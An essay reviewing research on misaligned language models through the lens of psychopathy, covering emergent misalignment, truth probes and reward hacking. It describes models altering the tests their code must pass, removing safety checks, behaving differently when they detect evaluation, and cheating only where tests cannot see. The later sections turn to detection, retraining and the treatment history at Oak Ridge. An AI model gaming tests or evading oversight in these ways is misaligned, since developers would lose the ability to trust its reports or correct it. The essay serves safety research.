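A questionnaire style explains much of Lulla and colleagues' results, including the failure to separate the three traits. It explains emergent misalignment less well, because fine-tuning only on computer code gives a model no style of answering moral questions to copy. The persona features and the comic-villain tone explain that better. Li and colleagues' finding that format matters suggests that style still plays some part.

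The best evidence for something deeper than acting comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). The study used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is reading a true or a false statement. On the study's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, stayed in character almost perfectly. But false beliefs from the character's era moved up the scale by only 0.05, so the model stated them without treating them as much truer than before.

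Emergent misalignment had a larger effect than role-playing. Probe scores for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When the researchers inserted false claims into the misaligned model's responses and then questioned it about them, it defended 56% of the claims, compared with 14% for the role-playing model. The comparison is rough because the two models were defending different claims, and a probe may detect how plausible a statement seems instead of whether the model believes it. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the misaligned model was not merely role-playing.

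This also makes the model different from psychopaths, who usually seem to know the facts and to judge right and wrong much as other people do. A model that has come to represent atrocity denial as closer to the truth is more like a convert to an ugly ideology.

However, a character that a model plays consistently enough may come to work like a disposition. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a more thorough kind of character training, in which the model learns a written account of a historical figure's worldview and then reflects on itself in that role. The trained model defended the figure's false beliefs 62% of the time, and those beliefs moved up the truth scale by 0.12. But Wang and colleagues quickly reversed emergent misalignment with harmless examples, which suggests that any such disposition is not deep. For now, emergent misalignment seems best described as a learned character that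 has partly changed what the model treats as true. The two dark-triad studies give much less reason to infer anything beyond acting and answering style.

### Misbehavior learned from reward

Most of these experiments made models behave worse by giving them bad answers to imitate or by strengthening tendencies they already had from pretraining. They cannot show what goals a model would form if developers rewarded it for results over a long period. Byrnes expects ruthlessness to come from optimizing for outcomes rather than from imitation, so even if these models perfectly resembled human psychopaths, that would be weak evidence about the systems he fears.

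Wang and colleagues had o3-mini answer questions and used another model to reward it for wrong answers, so it received a score for each attempt but no examples to copy. It also became broadly misaligned, and a version without safety training became more so. Reward can therefore bring out a villainous character, at least when it favors answers that such a character would give.

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored, is a more realistic problem than developers rewarding bad advice on purpose. Wang and colleagues trained a model from the o3-mini family on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model altered the tests its code had to pass. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

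The cheating model gave no misaligned answers on the test that had exposed the malicious models, but it had become more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task. GPT-4o changed similarly after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, and its toxic persona feature became somewhat more active, though much less so than in the openly malicious models.

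This is closer to the behavior that Nerantzi and Byrnes have in mind. The model showed no wish to hurt anyone, but it misled people and weakened oversight when that helped it finish. An ordinary employee might also behave this way after learning that the boss never checks. The experiment does not show whether the model had come to want high scores or had only picked up bad habits. A model that wants high scores should look for another way to get them when developers close the loophole, while a habit should fade once it no longer raises the score.

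Domingues and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reward hacking did cause emergent misalignment. Mia Taylor and colleagues found it with harmless tasks, and Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found it with the kind of reinforcement learning used to train commercial models. Wang and colleagues' clean result on the villain test therefore does not hold for reward hacking in general.

Reward can also cause harm without a loophole or a bad example. OpenAI trained one internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, with no training in refusing dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes encouraged suicide when a user asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. They think this behavior, which nobody had intended, generalized from training the model to comply with dangerous requests.

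Reward hacking seems hard to avoid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid worlds designed to test the safety of older learning systems, and concludes that hacking follows from having capable models pursue an imperfect measure of what people want. On this view, changing the details of the training would not be enough to stop it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that current models can reason about how developers evaluate them, so the problem is more than a collection of isolated bugs.

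All of these models learned from human writing before they were trained with rewards, so none of the experiments shows what reward would produce on its own. They also don't show whether a model that cheats is drawing on a dishonest human character or has simply found what works. A method from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) might help distinguish the two. Biddulph and Carroll repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to earn more reward, instead of adjusting its weights. In tasks with loopholes, the instructions that earned the most reward described the cheating strategies in plain language, and deleting those passages made the model behave better while keeping its legitimate improvements. Researchers could check whether such instructions tell the model to be a certain kind of person or only point out the loophole.

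## Whether experience with detecting and treating psychopaths carries over to AI

Prison psychologists have worked for decades on how to detect psychopaths and how to treat them. Their methods might help developers find out whether a model they suspect has bad aims, and decide what to do if it does, even if a misaligned AI's motives are nothing like a psychopath's.

### Do psychopaths fake their answers?

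Most personality questionnaires are easy to fake because anyone can see which answers look better. A man who wants parole will deny that he enjoys manipulating people, whether or not he does. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, but still has to decide whether to believe someone who may lie often and easily.

Many psychologists have distrusted psychopaths' self-descriptions. *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* (Ray, Hall and colleagues, 2013) combined 45 studies in which people completed both a psychopathy questionnaire and a scale for detecting distorted answers. Scales for "faking good" list virtues that hardly anyone has, so a person who claims many of them is probably exaggerating. Scales for "faking bad" include bizarre symptoms that real patients rarely report.

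More psychopathic people were slightly less likely to fake good (a correlation of −0.11) and more likely to fake bad (0.27). Callous and manipulative traits, the questionnaires' rough counterpart to Factor 1 of the PCL-R, had almost no relationship with either (0.00 and 0.07). These results do not support the fear that psychopaths routinely pose as better people than they are. But the participants had been promised confidentiality and had no obvious reason to lie. The analysis could not include people whose release from prison depended on their answers.

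Successful liars also distort the statistics, because they drop out of the group that researchers are trying to study. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people are callous, and that half of the callous people but only a tenth of the others fake their answers to look good. If everyone who fakes gets a low psychopathy score, the only high scorers will be the 50 callous people who answered honestly. Of the 950 low scorers, 140, or about 15%, will have faked. Callous people would appear more honest than everyone else, even though they faked five times as often.

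Ray and colleagues acknowledge having no independent measure of what the participants were really like, but they cite a study in which people's descriptions of their own psychopathic traits agreed considerably with descriptions by people who knew them. So psychopaths often seem willing to admit to their traits when little is at stake.

A language model under evaluation is more like a parole applicant than an anonymous volunteer, because its developers may retrain or discard it based on its answers. It can also describe itself incorrectly without lying, as may have happened with Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model.

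### Checking the story

PCL-R assessors read institutional files partly because a man who describes a happy marriage may have been arrested for beating his wife. But Olver notes in *Treatment of psychopathic offenders* that ratings from files alone tend to underestimate the interpersonal and affective traits, so researchers who have only files often lower the cut-off from 30 to 25. Relatives, coworkers and prison staff can describe how the man behaved when he was not trying to impress a psychologist.

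Psychologists who assess psychopathy can be biased. Their scores differ depending on whether the prosecution or the defense hired them, according to the University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma*. A company that tests its own AI model has a similar conflict of interest.

Each kind of evidence has a rough equivalent for AI:

| Evidence about a person | Equivalent for a model | Main weakness for a model |
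|---|---|---|
| Interview or questionnaire | Questions about itself | Training can change answers and behavior separately |
| Prison and hospital files | Logs of its actions and written reasoning | The written reasoning may omit what led to the action |
| Relatives, coworkers and staff | Reports from users and other AI systems | Each user sees only a few conversations |
| Conduct in different settings | Tests that vary the task, the stakes and the apparent supervision | Testers cannot safely offer a real chance to seize power |
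| Brain scans | Readings of internal activations | A reading may reflect a topic or role, not an aim |

Logs can be much more complete than a prison file, which covers only what someone noticed and wrote down. Developers can also repeat a test as often as they like. If a model cheats once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of catching it at least once in *n* attempts is:

P(caught) = 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

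This is about 95% for 3,000 attempts. But if the model cheats only when there is a sign that nobody is checking, and the test never includes that sign, even three million attempts won't reveal the cheating. Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Testers should therefore vary the cues a dishonest model might respond to, such as a notice that someone will review its work, and see whether its behavior changes.

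Researchers have used persona vectors and similar features of a model's internal activations to detect and suppress villainous characters, whereas brain scans have not given clinicians a reliable sign of psychopathy. These features still need interpretation, because a feature for manipulation may become active when the model is planning to manipulate someone or when it is summarizing a novel about a swindler.

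### The program at Oak Ridge

Many clinicians have believed that treatment cannot help psychopaths and may make them more dangerous. The belief that treatment makes them more dangerous comes largely from a program at Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric facility in Penetanguishene, Ontario. The psychiatrist Elliott Barker joined the facility in 1965 to set up a therapeutic community, in which patients share decisions and take responsibility for one another.

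*Barker v. Barker* (Morgan, 2020), a judgment on a lawsuit by 28 former patients, describes how the program worked. Professional staff were scarce, so patients treated one another. A former director of the unit agreed in court that these "teachers" were psychopaths "nine times out of ten", and that professionals mostly did not supervise them. Patients decided when to put another patient in restraints, and for how long. To break down the men's psychological defenses, the program gave them LSD, amphetamines and scopolamine, a drug that can cause delirium. Drugged men sometimes spent the day with one wrist strapped to another patient's.

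Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, report that groups of naked men spent up to two weeks in a room called the "total encounter capsule", where they ate through tubes in the wall. Nobody could opt out of the program. northeastNOW's *Psychiatrists, Ontario government liable for horrific patient abuse* (2020) reports that the judge held the psychiatrists and the Ontario government liable and ruled that degradation was "part of the design". An appeals court later upheld the judgment, according to CollingwoodToday's *Appeals court upholds ruling against two former Oak Ridge docs*.

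*Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992) compares 176 men who spent at least two years in the program with 146 similar offenders, most of whom went to prison instead. Over an average of more than ten years, 77% of the treated psychopaths and 55% of the untreated psychopaths committed another violent offense. Treatment seemed to help the offenders who were not psychopaths, whose rates were 22% with treatment and 39% without it.

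### Did the treatment make psychopaths worse?

The study was retrospective, based on old records, and the men were not randomly assigned to the program. Rice and colleagues matched the groups on age, criminal history and the offense that led to their confinement, but the groups could have differed in other ways. A general difference between hospital patients and prisoners would not easily explain the results, because the treated men did worse only if they were psychopaths.

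Skeem and colleagues point to punishment as another possible explanation. Staff sent psychopaths to a disciplinary program and to seclusion more often than other patients, and men who had received these punishments were more likely to reoffend. The punishments may have harmed the men or reduced the treatment they received, or staff may simply have punished the most violent men. Apparently nobody has reanalyzed the results to separate these explanations.

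Even if the program did make psychopaths more violent, it was very unusual. Rice and colleagues concluded that it was "the wrong program for serious psychopathic offenders". Others took the result as evidence that any treatment would backfire. Berg, Smith and colleagues (2013) trace that claim mainly to one study with limited methods. Larsen's review, *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?* (2020), found no evidence that PCL scores predict how well treatment works.

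The early evidence for optimism about treatment was weak too. In 2002 the psychologist Randall Salekin combined 42 studies and calculated that about 62% of treated patients benefited, compared with 20% of untreated patients. But as Olver explains, most of the studies had no untreated group, and many described a single patient. "Benefit" could mean more empathy in one study and fewer arrests in another.

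Skeem and colleagues provided a better test by following 871 psychiatric patients outside the prison system, 72 of whom they classed as psychopathic. Psychopathic patients who received enough outpatient treatment seemed to become less violent, as other patients did. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients who received more and less treatment, but patients who keep their appointments may still differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

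### Changing conduct without changing character

Recent Canadian programs mostly try to change psychopaths' behavior rather than their personality. Olver reports that Factor 1 traits are stable throughout life, with little evidence that targeting them in treatment reduces violence. Therapists therefore treat manipulation as an obstacle to manage, for example by staying in close contact with each other so that a patient cannot turn them against one another. They work with patients on anger, drug use, criminal attitudes and job skills.

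In one study, 32 psychopathic men who had completed such a program reoffended about as often as 32 similar untreated men. But the treated men's new prison sentences totaled just over half as much time, which suggests that their crimes were less serious.

Programs for young people have had somewhat better results. The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin takes boys whom ordinary juvenile institutions cannot manage, and responds to bad behavior with extra therapy as well as tighter security. *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features* (Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues, 2006) compared 56 highly psychopathic young offenders at Mendota with 85 in ordinary institutions. Those in ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offense within two years of release. Staff decided who went where, so the groups may have differed from the start,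 although the study adjusted for many known differences. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates such programs, calls Mendota promising but reports no significant difference in reoffending overall.

Callous children can also improve, though not always as much as others. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* (Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen, 2021) cites an earlier review in which 18 of 20 studies found poorer results for callous children. *Callous-Unemotional Traits Do Not Predict Functional Family Therapy Outcomes for Adolescents* (Thøgersen, Bjørnebekk and colleagues, 2021) reports a more recent study of 407 adolescents in family therapy. Callousness did not predict the outcome, but the study had no untreated group.

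*Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* describes a therapy for parents and children aged 3 to 7, after which the children had fewer callous traits but no significant increase in affective empathy. The children may have learned to treat people better without being more moved by other people's distress.

Bjørnebekk and Thøgersen also describe a study in which callous children responded as well as others when parents encouraged good behavior, but much less well to mild punishment. This difference between encouragement and punishment probably does not carry over to AI. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt's score with the average, so scoring good and bad behavior as 1 and 0 has the same effect as scoring them as 0 and −1. The algorithm also adjusts the model whether or not anything bothers it, so training does not depend on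 the sensitivity to scolding that a callous child may lack.

### Retraining a model

A therapist has to work through conversation, habits and sometimes drugs, but developers can edit a model's weights directly and restore an earlier version if the change does harm. They can also retrain one copy of a model, leave an identical copy alone and put both in the same situations many times, an experiment that was impossible at Oak Ridge. Any consistent difference between the copies must come from the retraining.

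Models can also change much faster than adult psychopaths, as Wang and colleagues showed when they quickly reversed emergent misalignment. But a modest amount of training had created that misalignment, and aims that a model developed over a long period of reinforcement might be much harder to remove.

It is also hard to tell whether retraining has changed a model's aims or only its behavior in tests. Suppose that each round of retraining corrects 80% of faulty models, teaches 5% to cheat only where the tests cannot detect it, and leaves 15% cheating openly. If developers keep retraining the open cheaters until none remain, the share of hidden cheaters will be:

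0.05 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 5.9%

Every model would pass, but about one in 17 would still cheat. Developers can look for those models with tests and readings of the models' internals that they never use in training, since the models have had less opportunity to learn how to pass them.

Research on sex offenders shows how hard it is to interpret good behavior during treatment. In 1999 Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree reported that psychopathic men who behaved well in a prison program were almost four times as likely as other offenders to commit a serious new offense, which suggested that the most skillful manipulators had fooled their therapists. The pattern disappeared in Barbaree's *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005), which used more complete police records. Olver gives the new rates of violent reoffending as 34% for psychopathic men who had behaved well and 30% for those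 who had behaved badly.

Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), in *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, then found that psychopathic men who responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offenses sooner, but the difference was no longer significant once they excluded men who had not completed the program. Good behavior in treatment was therefore not a warning sign, though it wasn't much reassurance either. The earlier belief that it was a warning sign came from incomplete records, and developers who log only part of what a model does could make the same mistake.

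At Oak Ridge, psychopaths ran one another's therapy because professionals were scarce. Developers use AI models to judge other models partly because human judges are slow and expensive. This carries a similar risk, since a judge that shares the faults of the model being trained may reward those faults.

Developers should therefore share the psychologists' distrust of self-description and, like them, compare conduct across settings. They have less reason to share the old pessimism about whether psychopaths can change, which was based in large part on one abusive program and concerned human minds, which nobody can edit or restore to an earlier state. The newer optimism does not carry over easily either, because the Canadian programs work mainly on the impulsive and antisocial habits of Factor 2, which a patient, strategic AI would not have. They leave callousness largely unchanged. Treating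 those habits may be enough to keep a man from getting into fights, but it would not correct an AI that behaves well only while someone can stop it.
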